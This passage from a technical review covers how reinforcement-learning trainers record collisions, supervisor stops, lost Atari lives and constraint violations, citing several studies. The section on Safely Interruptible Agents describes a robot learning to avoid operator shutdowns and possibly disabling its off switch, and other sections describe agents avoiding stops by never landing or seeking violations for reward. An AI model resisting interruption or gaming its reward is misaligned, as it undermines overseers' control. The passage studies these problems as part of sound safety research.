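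They then changed the length of each recovery in the recorded data to between 30 and 640 steps and trained small critics again, without centering. For 374 collisions the critics had not seen, they measured the share of the value after recovery that remained in the estimate for the action that caused the crash. With recovery-aware targets, this share fell from 0.80 at 30 steps to 0.31 at 640, while with terminal targets it hardly changed.

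This confirms that the recovery-aware critic responds to recovery time, but its error is large. The formula gives a surviving share of about 0.74 at 30 steps and 0.002 at 640, so the critic greatly underestimated the loss from a long recovery. An agent relying on it could fail to avoid crashes that keep the robot out of action for half a minute.

### Another algorithm and a real car

With SAC instead of TD-MPC2, the results were mixed. ReBound raised the average return from 7.1 to 14.1 on LabTrack-Sim and from 177.4 to 185.6 on MoscowRaceway, but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben. The terminal SAC agent's return of 256.5 there was also higher than any TD-MPC2 agent's. Honda and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how the algorithm uses its critic. SAC's actor follows the critic's gradient directly, while TD-MPC2 uses several critics, and only at the end of a short plan.

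One terminal agent and one ReBound agent were trained on the real car. In ten test drives that ended at the first collision, the terminal agent averaged a return of 2.2 and the ReBound agent 73.3. When driving continued through recoveries, the terminal agent averaged a return of 3.9 and a speed of 1.36 metres per second, while the ReBound agent averaged 68.3 and 2.00 metres per second.

These gaps are large, but one training run per method can't separate the effect of the update from luck, and neither could more test drives with the same two trained policies. In simulation, the terminal agent's returns on LabTrack-Sim had a mean of 52.9 and a standard deviation of 64.4. The ReBound car later continued training on a longer course, where it averaged 20.5 metres per test drive, about half a lap, but there was no terminal agent to compare it with.

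### When a collision means failure

Wang and colleagues had a good reason to record every collision as terminal, even though their navigating robots, like the racing car, could continue afterwards. In real use, a collision would count as failure, and the robot would get no credit for what it did next. The racing car is meant to drive on after a crash, so recording the crash as terminal would wrongly treat it as the end of the car's run.

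Wang and colleagues recorded each collision as terminal, but the robot was still touching the obstacle afterwards, and its next action could move it away. If the program had stored that step in the usual way, the critic would have learned that being up against an obstacle can lead to reward. They therefore left out the first step after a collision unless it caused another collision, in which case they stored it as a further failure.

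Robots allowed two collisions per episode reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than robots reset after every collision. Both groups used the same terminal target, so the trainer can choose when to reset the robot separately from what value to record at the stop.

Allowing many collisions per episode also requires filtering out repeated failures. With a budget of 50 collisions per episode, collisions made up 9.8% of the candidate data. The filter discarded any collision where the robot's heading had changed by less than 3 degrees since the last one, which cut the share of collisions in the stored data to 0.67%. In the unfamiliar environment, the gap in success rate between the best and worst collision budgets narrowed from 9.4 percentage points to 4.6.

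### Stops by a supervisor

A supervisor can stop a robot before anything has gone wrong. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) train agents to learn from such emergency stops without access to the task's real reward. An agent starts from an imperfect policy, usually copied from demonstrations. It receives −1 when the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise, and a further term keeps it close to its starting policy. In most of the experiments, the supervisor is a program that stops the agent when its action is much worse than the best one available.

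In one test, the reward for a stop was also set to zero, so an agent controlling a simulated lunar lander had no reason to change its starting policy. But when the program recorded stops as terminations, the agent learned to avoid them anyway, and its success rate collapsed.

Pronovost and colleagues attribute this to the other reward that the agent loses when the episode ends. Here, that reward came from the term for staying close to the starting policy and a bonus for varied actions, which together must have been positive.

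Their remedy is to record each stop as a truncation, with the target −1 + γV(s′). The penalty for a stop is then exactly 1, and the trainer can set its weight relative to staying close to the starting policy. The correction also fits their theory, which assumes that the supervisor does not change how the environment works.

An agent can usually avoid stops in many ways, some of which can conflict with the task. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids every stop. But if the supervisor stops the lander only for descending too fast near the ground, the lander can avoid all stops by never landing. Agents trained only to avoid stops did this, while agents that also stayed close to their starting policy learned to land.

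The term that keeps the agent close to the starting policy mattered even more when the supervisor reacted late. With no delay, the lander succeeded in 99% of flights with the term and 62% without it. With a delay of 32 steps, it succeeded in 99% with the term and 1% without it.

Recording a stop as a truncation can't replace the experience that the stop prevented. Pronovost and colleagues showed this by adding random false alarms. When 90% of otherwise good flights would have ended in a false alarm, the lander still succeeded 91% of the time. At 99%, its success rate fell to 61% because it rarely reached the later part of a flight.

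### An observer who loses patience

Some supervisors, such as a car's passengers, will still be there after training, so the agent should learn what leads to a stop. Tennenholtz and colleagues model the observer as someone who adds up hidden costs. Each action has a cost that the agent can't see, and the probability of a stop on the current step is

1/(1 + e^(b − C)),

where C is the total cost so far and b sets how patient the observer is. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

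Suppose b = 5 and the passenger dislikes the car collecting coins, each of which adds 1 to the total. The probability of a stop is 0.7% per step with no coins, 1.8% after one, 27% after four and 50% after five. The fifth coin therefore adds about 20 times as much risk as the first, although the agent also has less expected future reward to lose by then. The higher probability persists on later steps, so the agent can be stopped long after the action that annoyed the passenger.

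A critic given only the current view of the road can't represent this, because the same view has a different value after no coins than after five. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore estimate how much each action contributes to a stop and include the running total in the agent's state. Steps without a stop also inform the estimate, because the total was probably still low at those steps. In their driving game, the observer forgets anything more than 30 decisions old.

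A fourth way to record a stop is to use the estimated probability of continuing as a discount factor. The program then reduces future reward before a stop happens, in proportion to the probability of stopping.

The table gives average rewards over five training runs, excluding penalties. In the coin task, the formula above determined the stops. In the driving task, a network determined when to stop the car. It was trained on 512 stops by five people who had been told to intervene when they felt "continual discomfort".

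| Agent | Coins | Model of human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Standard, with memory of past steps | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Standard, with a fixed penalty at each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| With estimated stop probability | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| The same, with a penalty for estimated cost | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The agent with a memory could in principle have inferred the passenger's mood from its history, but it did no better than the standard agent on human stops and worse on coins. A fixed penalty helped somewhat. Estimating the stop probability helped in both tasks but increased training time by 67% on average.

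An action's effect on the chance of a stop is hardest to learn when a stop is almost certain or almost impossible. After ten coins in the example above, the probability of a stop is already 99.3%, and another coin raises it by only 0.4 percentage points. The agent would need a lot of data to detect so small a difference.

### Interruptions that should not affect the agent

In other cases, the designer wants the agent to learn nothing from a stop. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. These shutdowns reduce the expected reward for fetching a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although the designer considers fetching boxes more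 important. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch.

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour. The operator imposes a different policy, such as stepping back from a cliff, and the environment continues as usual. An agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

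This can fail. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can repeat a safe action that earns 0.9 per step, for a value of 1.8. It can also take a route that earns 1 per step, for a value of 2 if uninterrupted, but passes through a state where the operator may force it to take an action worth 0. If the operator does this at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore choose the safe action and never enter the state where it can be interrupted.

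Q-learning avoids this bias because its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a), which uses the best action available in the next state even if the operator imposed another. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the robot actually took next, so its estimates include the effects of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

Their proof for Q-learning requires:

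- a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other;
- bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed;
- a policy that explores less and less over time;
- interruptions that leave the agent free often enough to try every action in every state infinitely many times.

The last condition means the operator can't interrupt with certainty from the start. In one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and the probability of an interruption is capped at 1 − 1/√n. The cap is 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. The chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is then at least 1/n, which falls slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action.

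This guarantee would not hold if the program recorded each interruption as a termination. The target would then be r, and the probability of being interrupted would lower the value of every action that leads to an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes is also likely to introduce a bias. In the warehouse example, it would remove the rainy days from the robot's experience.

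The guarantee also applies only in the limit of endless learning, and the proof doesn't cover neural networks. Both assume that the reward function is already correct. An operator who keeps pulling a robot back from a cliff prevents the damage, but a safely interruptible robot doesn't learn from those interventions that it should stay away. If the reward function doesn't penalise going over the edge, the robot will keep walking towards it whenever that earns more reward.

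## Treating a lost life as the end of the episode in Atari games

In many Atari games the player has several lives, and the game ends when the last is lost. Losing an earlier life is therefore damage that the agent can recover from, like the racing car's collisions, but trainers often record it as the end of the episode. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) introduced this practice with the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. During training, the learning target at a lost life was only the immediate reward, r, with no value added for the rest of the game. During evaluation, the agent played until the game was over, and its score covered all its lives.

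Atari games rarely give a negative reward for losing a life. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) points out that almost all of them give positive rewards. An agent trained on whole games therefore has to learn that losing a life is bad from the points it later fails to score. This is often difficult, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of how researchers use the standard software for training agents on these games.

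### What a life is worth

Suppose a game gives 1 point per step, the agent loses a life with probability 0.01 on each step, and it can see how many lives it has left. At γ = 0.99, its value with k lives left is

Vₖ = 1 + 0.99(0.99Vₖ + 0.01Vₖ₋₁), with V₀ = 0.

Losing a life reduces the agent's expected discounted return by 0.99(Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁). If the program records every lost life as terminal, the agent values each life as though it were the last.

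| Lives left | Value, if only game over is terminal | Price of a life, if only game over is terminal | Price of a life, if each lost life is terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.95 | 3.05 | 49.75 |
| 4 | 93.87 | 6.13 | 49.75 |
| 3 | 87.69 | 12.31 | 49.75 |
| 2 | 75.25 | 24.75 | 49.75 |
| 1 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 49.75 |

Losing the first of five lives lowers the agent's expected return only slightly, because it only makes the game end sooner, hundreds of steps from now, and discounting shrinks the effect. A small drop in expected return is also hard to learn. In the earlier example with noisy rewards, the agent needed about 412 samples to detect a difference of 0.005 in hazard when the drop was 49.75. When the drop is 3.05, it needs about 4,700.

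Treating a lost life as terminal makes the agent place a higher value on each life, which can also be closer to what the evaluation measures, since game scores are not discounted. In this example, the agent scores an average of 100 points per life. With four or five lives left, an agent trained on whole games would give up a life for a single bonus of 10 points, lowering its expected score, while an agent trained with each lost life as terminal would refuse.

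But valuing a life that highly is wrong when lives are not what limits the score. If the game stops at a fixed time and the agent never runs out of lives, losing one only interrupts play briefly. The Q\*bert agent described earlier gave up lives for points and then earned the lives back, although Roderick and colleagues find it hard to imagine a situation in which the best policy would lose a life.

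### Marking the step or restarting the game

A program that records a lost life as terminal can either restart the game or continue with the next life. In both cases the learning target for the step that loses the life is just the reward r, but the agent sees different states afterwards.

| What the program does at a lost life | Learning target | Where the agent plays next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r + γV(s′) | The next life |
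| Marks the step as terminal | r | The next life |
| Marks the step and restarts the game | r | The start of the game |

If an agent has a 0.01 chance of losing a life at each step, only 0.7% of first lives last beyond 500 steps. If the program restarts the game after every lost life, the agent rarely sees anything later than that. If the program only marks the step as the end of an episode and lets the game continue, an agent with five lives is still playing after 500 steps in 44% of games.

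Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, part of a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, takes the second approach. It reports the end of an episode at each lost life but restarts the game only when no lives remain, which keeps all states reachable, according to a comment in the code. After any other lost life, it takes one step without pressing anything and play continues.

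If the game continues after a lost life, the start of each life depends on how the agent played the previous one. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, a new life begins with whatever bricks the last one left. Roderick and colleagues object that the process is then no longer Markovian, but the rules for moving from one screen to the next have not changed, and the value of a given screen still doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The policy does change how often the agent practises from each starting position. The agent also has no reason to leave itself a good position for its next life, because the learning rule gives no weight to rewards from that life.

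### Comparisons on the same games

Roderick and colleagues trained DQN agents for 50 million steps on Breakout and on Seaquest, an underwater game with more moving objects and longer episodes. They tested the agents every 250,000 steps. In Breakout, the agent whose training episodes ended at each lost life improved much faster. The agent trained on whole games reached a similar score about halfway through training, but its results varied far more. In Seaquest, the agent whose episodes ended at each lost life did better throughout.

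They then took the best networks they had trained with lost lives as terminal and tested each over 30 games. The networks averaged 339 points in Breakout and 6,309 in Seaquest, compared with 401 and 5,286 for the original DQN. These scores confirm that the researchers had reproduced DQN reasonably well, but don't measure the effect of the life signal. The evidence for that effect is a pair of learning curves for each game, and the researchers mention no repeated runs. This matters because they also found that DQN's average in Breakout could fall from over 400 to about 200 with further training.

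Treating a lost life as the end of the episode seems to have hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trained an actor-critic agent that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. In a version of the game that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, the average score after 200 million frames was 142.5 when a lost life ended the episode and 1,127 when it did not. The highest scores were 500 and 3,600, respectively.

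One plausible explanation is that the agent became too careful to explore because losing a life also meant losing all its future exploration bonuses. Bellemare and colleagues say only that losing a life in this game, and in most others, is very different from starting a new episode. They call their finding anecdotal, and the paper reports its numbers inconsistently. Its main table lists the score of 142.5 under the setting that the text describes as having no life signal. The table also gives 273.7 for both versions of the deterministic game, which may be a misprint.

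Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared the two rules using Dopamine, a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, with five runs per condition. Ending episodes at a lost life improved scores in some of the simpler games. The choice of rule sometimes made a dramatic difference, though less so for DQN than for the newer agents they tested. They also published these results as curves, so the exact size of the effect in each game is hard to determine.

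Castro and colleagues also list the settings used for the published versions of four well-known agents: DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN. All four treated a lost life as the end of an episode. When Castro and colleagues retrained them under common settings that ended episodes only at game over, the best agent in Seaquest changed from C51 to IQN. Several other settings changed at the same time, so the treatment of lost lives may not be the cause.

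Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test in *Beyond The Rainbow*, which combines six improvements with Rainbow. They distinguish ending the episode at a lost life from "life information", where the program stores a terminal step but the episode continues. They trained their agent with and without life information on games from Atari-5, a set of five games whose scores closely track those of the full collection. They concluded from the resulting curves that scores obtained with life information cannot be compared with scores obtained without it.

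In their main results, the agent equalled or beat human experts in 52 of 60 games without the signal, although it might have learned faster or scored more with it. Its discount factor of 0.997 may be one reason it played well. In the five-life example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.997 increases the value lost with the first life from 3.05 to 26.8 when only game over ends the episode.

Treating a lost life as the end of the episode doesn't always change a study's conclusions. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that agents learning from a shared pool of experience often did worse individually than an agent trained alone. They first ended episodes only at game over, and they found the same problem when they repeated the comparison with episodes ending at each lost life.

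### The arguments for and against

Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game ends, mainly because the benchmark is meant to test whether one agent can learn many games without game-specific help. A life counter provides such help by identifying an important event that the agent would otherwise have to discover. They also doubt that ending episodes at a lost life helps the agent much, citing the result from Montezuma's Revenge.

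Roderick and colleagues favour the signal but share part of this concern. They warn that a method relying on it may be hard to extend to real robots or open-ended games, which lack such a strong signal. This warning applies less to robots that can detect a fall or an overloaded motor, as many of those described earlier do, but it is still a fair objection to using Atari scores as evidence of general ability.

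The other objection, from Castro and colleagues, is that an agent can't learn the true consequences of losing a life if the learning rule discards everything that happens afterwards. In the five-life example, such an agent overestimates the harm of losing its first life by a factor of 16, and it never learns that a mistake matters more on the last life than on the first.

Those who keep the signal usually argue that it helps the critic. Stable-Baselines3's documentation, *Atari Wrappers*, gives this as DeepMind's reason for using the signal in DQN. The sample counts above support the argument. Roderick and colleagues add that many people know from their first game that losing a life is bad, so giving an agent the same knowledge seems reasonable. They describe the signal as informing the agent that it should avoid losing a life "at all costs", which is too strong because losing a life still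 reduces the agent's return by only a finite amount.

### When the end of the episode gives away the task

An agent that never sees the score can still learn much of a game from an end-of-episode signal. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, observe that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 at death is enough for a high score in some games. They give the example of Breakout, where an agent that keeps the ball in play for longer breaks more bricks and so scores higher. They give no figures for this, but it matches the earlier experiment in which a constant reward taught the one-legged Hopper robot to move.

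A survival reward works in Breakout only if the ball is in play. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Arcade Learning Environment, lists Breakout among the games where the player must press fire to start and to resume after each lost life. Unless the program presses fire for it, an agent rewarded only for staying alive could collect the reward without ever serving the ball.

Ending the episode at death would have been a problem for Burda and colleagues because they wanted to know what agents would learn from curiosity alone. Their agents received a reward for reaching screens that a second network predicted badly. This reward is never negative, so if death had ended the episode, it would also have acted as a bonus for staying alive. A good score might then have come from avoiding death rather than from curiosity.

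They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal and always bootstrapped from the next state, even when that was the start of a new game. Death became an ordinary step, which the agents had reason to avoid only if what followed was less interesting. The agents did learn to avoid it, because dying took them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

When the agent dies in this setup, it misses curiosity reward until it gets back to where it was. Suppose unfamiliar screens give a reward of 1 per step forever, and an agent that dies needs 100 steps without reward to reach them again. At γ = 0.99, its value falls from 100 to 36.6. Discounted by one step, the loss from dying is 0.99 × 63.4 = 62.8. The designer doesn't have to set the size of this loss, which grows as the agent gets further into the game.

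Agents trained on curiosity, without seeing the score or the end of an episode, collected more game reward than a random player in 70% to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how the program represented the screen. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works because game designers reward players for reaching something new. An agent can therefore learn to survive without a terminal signal, but only where survival leads to something the agent is rewarded for.

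### Current practice

Most current software does not end an episode at a lost life unless the researcher turns that option on. The Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers to leave it off, and asks those who use it to report it clearly. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, the option is off by default. When it is on, the program reports a termination at every lost life. If the training loop then restarts the whole game, the agent will encounter only what it can reach on its first life.

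EnvPool, a library that runs many games in parallel, has two options for handling a lost life, both off by default. The first ends the episode when a life is lost but restarts the game only at game over. The second sets the discount factor to zero on that step and leaves the episode running. Turning on the second option has no effect in the more common Gym interface, which does not pass a discount factor to the agent.

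PyTorch's *EndOfLifeTransform* labels lost lives separately from the end of the episode. A researcher can then choose whether the learning rule treats a lost life as terminal, without changing which states the agent visits.

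## Ending the future only in part, in proportion to the damage

A robot can exceed a torque limit by a little or a lot, whereas a player in an Atari game either loses a life or doesn't. Even so, trainers have usually picked an event, typically a fall, and ended the robot's episode when it happened. Newer methods take away only part of the future reward, and more of it for a larger violation.

### Ending the episode outright

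In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded motions such as backflips and spin kicks. An episode ended when the character's torso or head touched the ground, and the character received no reward for the time remaining. The reward combined several measures of how closely the character matched the recording. None of these could be negative, so falling always reduced the character's total reward.

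Ending the episode at a fall also changed the training data. A fallen character can rarely resume the motion, so without termination, most early data would show it struggling on the ground. Peng and colleagues argue that the network would then use much of its capacity to model those states.

They found that early termination and starting each episode at a random point in the recording were both critical for learning highly dynamic skills. Random starts make up for a weakness of early termination, which is that a character that can't yet land gets a lower return for attempting a backflip than for staying on its feet, so it has little incentive to practise. If some episodes start in mid-air, it can learn to land before it learns to take off. Training often failed on the hardest motions when episodes had a fixed starting point and a fixed length.

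The early-terminated decision process of Sun and colleagues ends an episode once damage exceeds a limit. The final reward must be low enough that the agent doesn't gain by ending the episode early. In their maze experiments, the agent had 32 steps to find a goal without touching lava, and received 30 for each step at the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Wandering for the whole episode gives −3.2. If lava had ended the episode with no further reward, an agent that couldn't find the goal would have done better to touch the lava early. Sun and colleagues set the final reward to −10, which makes touching lava worse than wandering.

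The agent, which had a memory of its recent steps, succeeded in 10 out of 10 cases in the easy version and 8 out of 10 in the hard one. Two algorithms designed to keep damage within a limit did much worse. Constrained policy optimisation succeeded in 4 easy cases and no hard ones, and PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty succeeded in 3 easy cases and 1 hard one. The standard algorithm TD3, without a memory, succeeded in 2 cases in each version, so the memory probably accounts for much of the improvement.

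For tasks that allow some damage, their shortcut is to end the episode at the first unit of damage. With this shortcut, a simulated car also took less damage and earned more reward than when it was given its remaining damage allowance and time as input. The shortcut fails in their example of an agent that starts inside a ring of harmful states and may cross it once. If the first crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do outside the ring.

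### Constraints as terminations

A walking robot can have dozens of limits, on its torques, joint speeds, contact forces and posture. An untrained robot breaks at least one of them almost all the time, so ending the episode at any violation leaves it with almost nothing to learn from. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", propose a graded version. At each step, the program does the following:

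1. It measures how far the robot exceeds each limit, counting zero if the robot is within it.
2. It divides each violation by a running average of the largest violation of that limit in recent batches of experience, and caps the result at 1.
3. It multiplies the result by a maximum termination probability, which the trainer chooses for each limit.
4. It takes the largest of these numbers across all limits and calls it δ (delta).
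5. It multiplies the reward by 1 − δ and gives the learning rule δ as the termination flag, in place of the usual 0 or 1.

The learning target then becomes

(1 − δ)(r + γV(s′)).

(One sentence in the paper says to multiply the rewards by δ, but the algorithm and the equations use 1 − δ.)

Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the robot applies 4, the running maximum violation is 2, and the maximum termination probability is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125. In the running example without damage, the target falls from 100 to 87.5.

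As with a known hazard, ending the future only in part avoids sampling noise. Ending the episode at random with probability 0.125 would give targets of 0 or 100, with the same average but a standard deviation of 33.

The table shows the effect of different values of δ in the running example. The last column gives the extra reward, 100δ/(1 − δ), that would make a single violation worthwhile if the agent received it on the violating step.

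| δ | Value after one violation | Value if the robot violates on every step | Extra reward that justifies one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 95 | 15.97 | 5.26 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 2.91 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None is enough |

Even a small δ adds up to a large loss if the violation continues, because each violating step reduces future reward again. At δ = 1, no reward on the violating step can make the violation worthwhile, because the program removes that reward too. Under ordinary termination, the agent keeps the reward for its last step, so a large enough reward can make it worthwhile to end the episode.

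After a violation, the simulator keeps running without a reset, and the program records what the robot does next. Suppose the robot is outside a limit and δ = 0.25. Its value is 75 if it returns within the limit on the next step and 2.91 if it stays outside forever, so it has a strong reason to return. If δ were 1 for every violation, both values would be 0 and the robot would have no reason to prefer either option.

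Dividing each violation by the recent maximum makes the rule stricter as the robot improves. If the largest torque violation falls from 10 newton-metres to 1, a violation of 1 newton-metre gives δ = 0.25 instead of 0.025. The worst violation in a batch therefore counts as severe even when all the violations are tiny.

Chane-Sane and colleagues call a limit hard if its maximum termination probability is 1. They used hard limits for foot impact forces and for collisions of the knees or body. For the other limits, they raised the maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore freely at first. Under their formula, even a hard limit removes all future reward only when the violation reaches its recent maximum, and a violation half that size removes half of the future reward.

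### Results on a four-legged robot

The first test was walking on flat ground in simulation, with more than 60 constraint terms and four training runs per method. N-P3O, the main comparison, is a constrained version of PPO that Chane-Sane and colleagues reimplemented.

| Method | Total reward | Time with a joint above its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End the future at any violation | 0 | – |
| Graded, with every limit hard | 0 | – |
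| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

Ending the episode at any violation failed completely here, although it had worked for Sun and colleagues in tasks with a few clearly forbidden events. Reducing the future reward in proportion to the violation was not enough by itself, as the second row shows. The robot learned only when most violations left it at least three-quarters of its future reward.

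Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested the method on a real Solo-12 robot, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and climb a 24-centimetre platform, roughly its own height. External cameras tracked the robot so that the program could look up the shape of the terrain around it. The robot attempted each obstacle ten times for each of four training runs. It succeeded 79.4% of the time and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time.

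Most of the failures were on the sideways stairs, which the robot often did not attempt to climb. In a second version, failing to follow the commanded speed also counted as a violation, so standing still reduced future reward too. Success on the sideways stairs rose from 42.5% to 85%, and overall success rose to 90.6%, but the robot spent 1.7% of the time above a torque limit. The trade-off between recklessness and passivity therefore remains, and the trainer now controls it by choosing which limits to include.

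That list can also be too strict. Some limits, such as keeping the body level, were there only to make the robot walk naturally, and the program normally switched them off on rough ground. When they stayed on everywhere, overall success fell to 34.4%, because a robot can't climb a platform without tilting.

### Stochastic decision horizons

Milosevic and colleagues reach almost the same learning rule from their survival constraint, whose link to reward offsets came up earlier. They convert violations into a continuation probability,

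α = e^(−λ(c₁ + c₂ + …)),

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the sizes of the violations and λ (lambda) sets how much they matter. The reward becomes αr and the discount factor γα, so the target is α(r + γV(s′)). This is the CaT target with α in place of 1 − δ.

This method adds up all violations, whereas CaT counts only the worst one, so under CaT breaking five limits is penalised no more than breaking the worst of them alone. At λ = 0.2, a total violation of 1 gives α = 0.82 and a total of 10 gives 0.14. This method also has no running maximum, so the trainer has to choose λ and the limits to suit the size of typical violations. The program stores the original rewards and violations so that it can recalculate α for old experience when λ changes.

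Milosevic and colleagues also ask what happens to the agent's decisions after a violation has ended its future. This matters for algorithms that charge the agent for departing from a reference policy. If the reference picks each of four actions equally often, an agent that always picks the same one pays κ ln 4, or 1.39κ, per step, where κ sets the size of the charge. There are two consistent answers:

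- Under the absorbing-state reading, the agent makes no more decisions, so a violation reduces future charges as well as future rewards. This gives a version of SAC called AS-SAC.
- Under virtual termination, only the reward stops. The agent keeps making decisions and pays the usual charges for them. This gives VT-MPO, based on an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update.

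Programmers can introduce an error into the absorbing-state version by using ordinary SAC code. That code usually replaces the charge with an entropy bonus, which differs from it only by a constant, κ ln 4 per step in this example with four actions. The constant doesn't affect the best policy in an endless task, but once violations shorten the future, the total it adds to the reward depends on what the agent does. The charge is never positive, so it gives the agent a reason to end its future, while the entropy bonus is never negative and gives it a reason to survive. Milosevic and colleagues give an example in which dropping the constant changes the best policy.

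The main experiment trained three simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles to walk with little effort. Violations included missing the target speed, hitting the ground with a force of more than 1.3 times body weight, and exceeding torque limits. λ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps, and the humanoids trained with VT-MPO learned to walk stably within about 5 to 10 million steps.

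The comparison method, Effort Weight Adaptation, keeps adjusting its penalty for effort during training. At their peaks, both methods matched human recordings for about 76%, 70% and 64% of the walking cycle on the three models, differing by less than two percentage points on each. On the 90-muscle model, VT-MPO peaked after 21 million steps and Effort Weight Adaptation after 90 million. This is weak evidence that VT-MPO learns faster, because each method had three training runs and the curves were noisy, but VT-MPO's training was also visibly steadier. Successful AS-SAC runs matched human walking even better on the simplest model, at nearly 90%, but results varied more between runs.

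### Where survival can't replace a damage budget

Many safety benchmarks set a budget for total damage, but a survival rule does not enforce one. With the formula above, the probability of surviving total damage G is e^(−λG), so the survival rule controls the average of e^(−λG), while a budget controls the average of G.

Suppose the budget is 25 and λ = 0.2. If the total damage follows an exponential distribution, meeting the budget is equivalent to having a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + 0.2 × 25) = 0.167. A policy that causes no damage in half of its runs has a survival probability of at least 0.5, so it passes this test no matter how much damage it causes in the other half. Milosevic and colleagues prove that average damage can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same, even in a task with two states and two actions.

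The agent also makes the same choice in a given state whether it has used none of its damage budget or nearly all of it, because past damage reduces the value of all its remaining options by the same factor. A trainer who wants the agent to become more careful as the budget runs out has to add the running total of damage to the state.

Milosevic and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with damage budgets. Overall, both did much less damage than an unconstrained agent and still earned competitive rewards. VT-MPO balanced reward and damage better. To predict where the survival rule would work, the researchers measured how total damage was distributed under an unconstrained policy. The distribution came closest to the required form for two simulated running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah.

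In CarButton, where the distribution did not fit, AS-SAC with a fixed λ either exceeded the budget or earned very little reward. In PointGoal, neither algorithm met the budget after 1 million steps, but after 3 million, AS-SAC averaged 23.3 units of damage against a limit of 25. The standard deviation was 11.4, so some runs may well have exceeded the limit. A poor fit therefore suggests that the survival rule may miss the budget, but doesn't prove that it will.

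### Negative rewards make violations pay

A violation multiplies r + γV(s′) by 1 − δ, which lowers the value only if that sum is positive. At δ = 0.5, a reward of −1 becomes −0.5. In the running example with −1 per step, one such violation raises the value from −100 to −50, and violating on every step raises it to −0.99. The agent would then seek out violations, just as it seeks termination when rewards are negative.

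Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are non-negative, and treat rewards with a lower bound as equivalent. A trainer can make such rewards non-negative by adding a constant, but this also gives survival more weight, which changes how much reward the robot will give up to stay within its limits. Milosevic and colleagues had to add such a constant for Safety Gymnasium, where some rewards are negative.

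*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) concludes that multiplying a walking robot's reward by 1 − δ creates a less obvious incentive to violate limits. Rewards for walking robots usually include penalties for power use and jerky movement. Power rises with torque and joint speed, which are also subject to limits, so a robot that exceeds a limit tends to use a lot of power. Multiplying the reward by 1 − δ then shrinks the power penalty when it would otherwise be large.

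A violation raises the agent's return only when the penalties it expects outweigh the rewards. Suppose a step earns 2 for the task and loses 1 for power, and the discounted future is worth 99. A violation with δ = 0.5 shrinks the power penalty by 0.5, but it also removes 1 in task reward and 49.5 in future reward, so the agent's return falls by 50. Penalties are most likely to outweigh rewards early in training, when a robot moves a lot and achieves little.

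The remedy in the lunar study is to make every part of the reward non-negative. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power P, the program adds a reward of e^(−P/μ), where μ sets the scale. This reward is 1 at zero power and approaches 0 as power rises, so a violation can never increase the return. But the reward barely changes once power is high. Doubling P from 5μ to 10μ lowers it by only 0.007. At δ = 1 the power reward disappears along with everything else, so the agent still has no reason to save power on that step.

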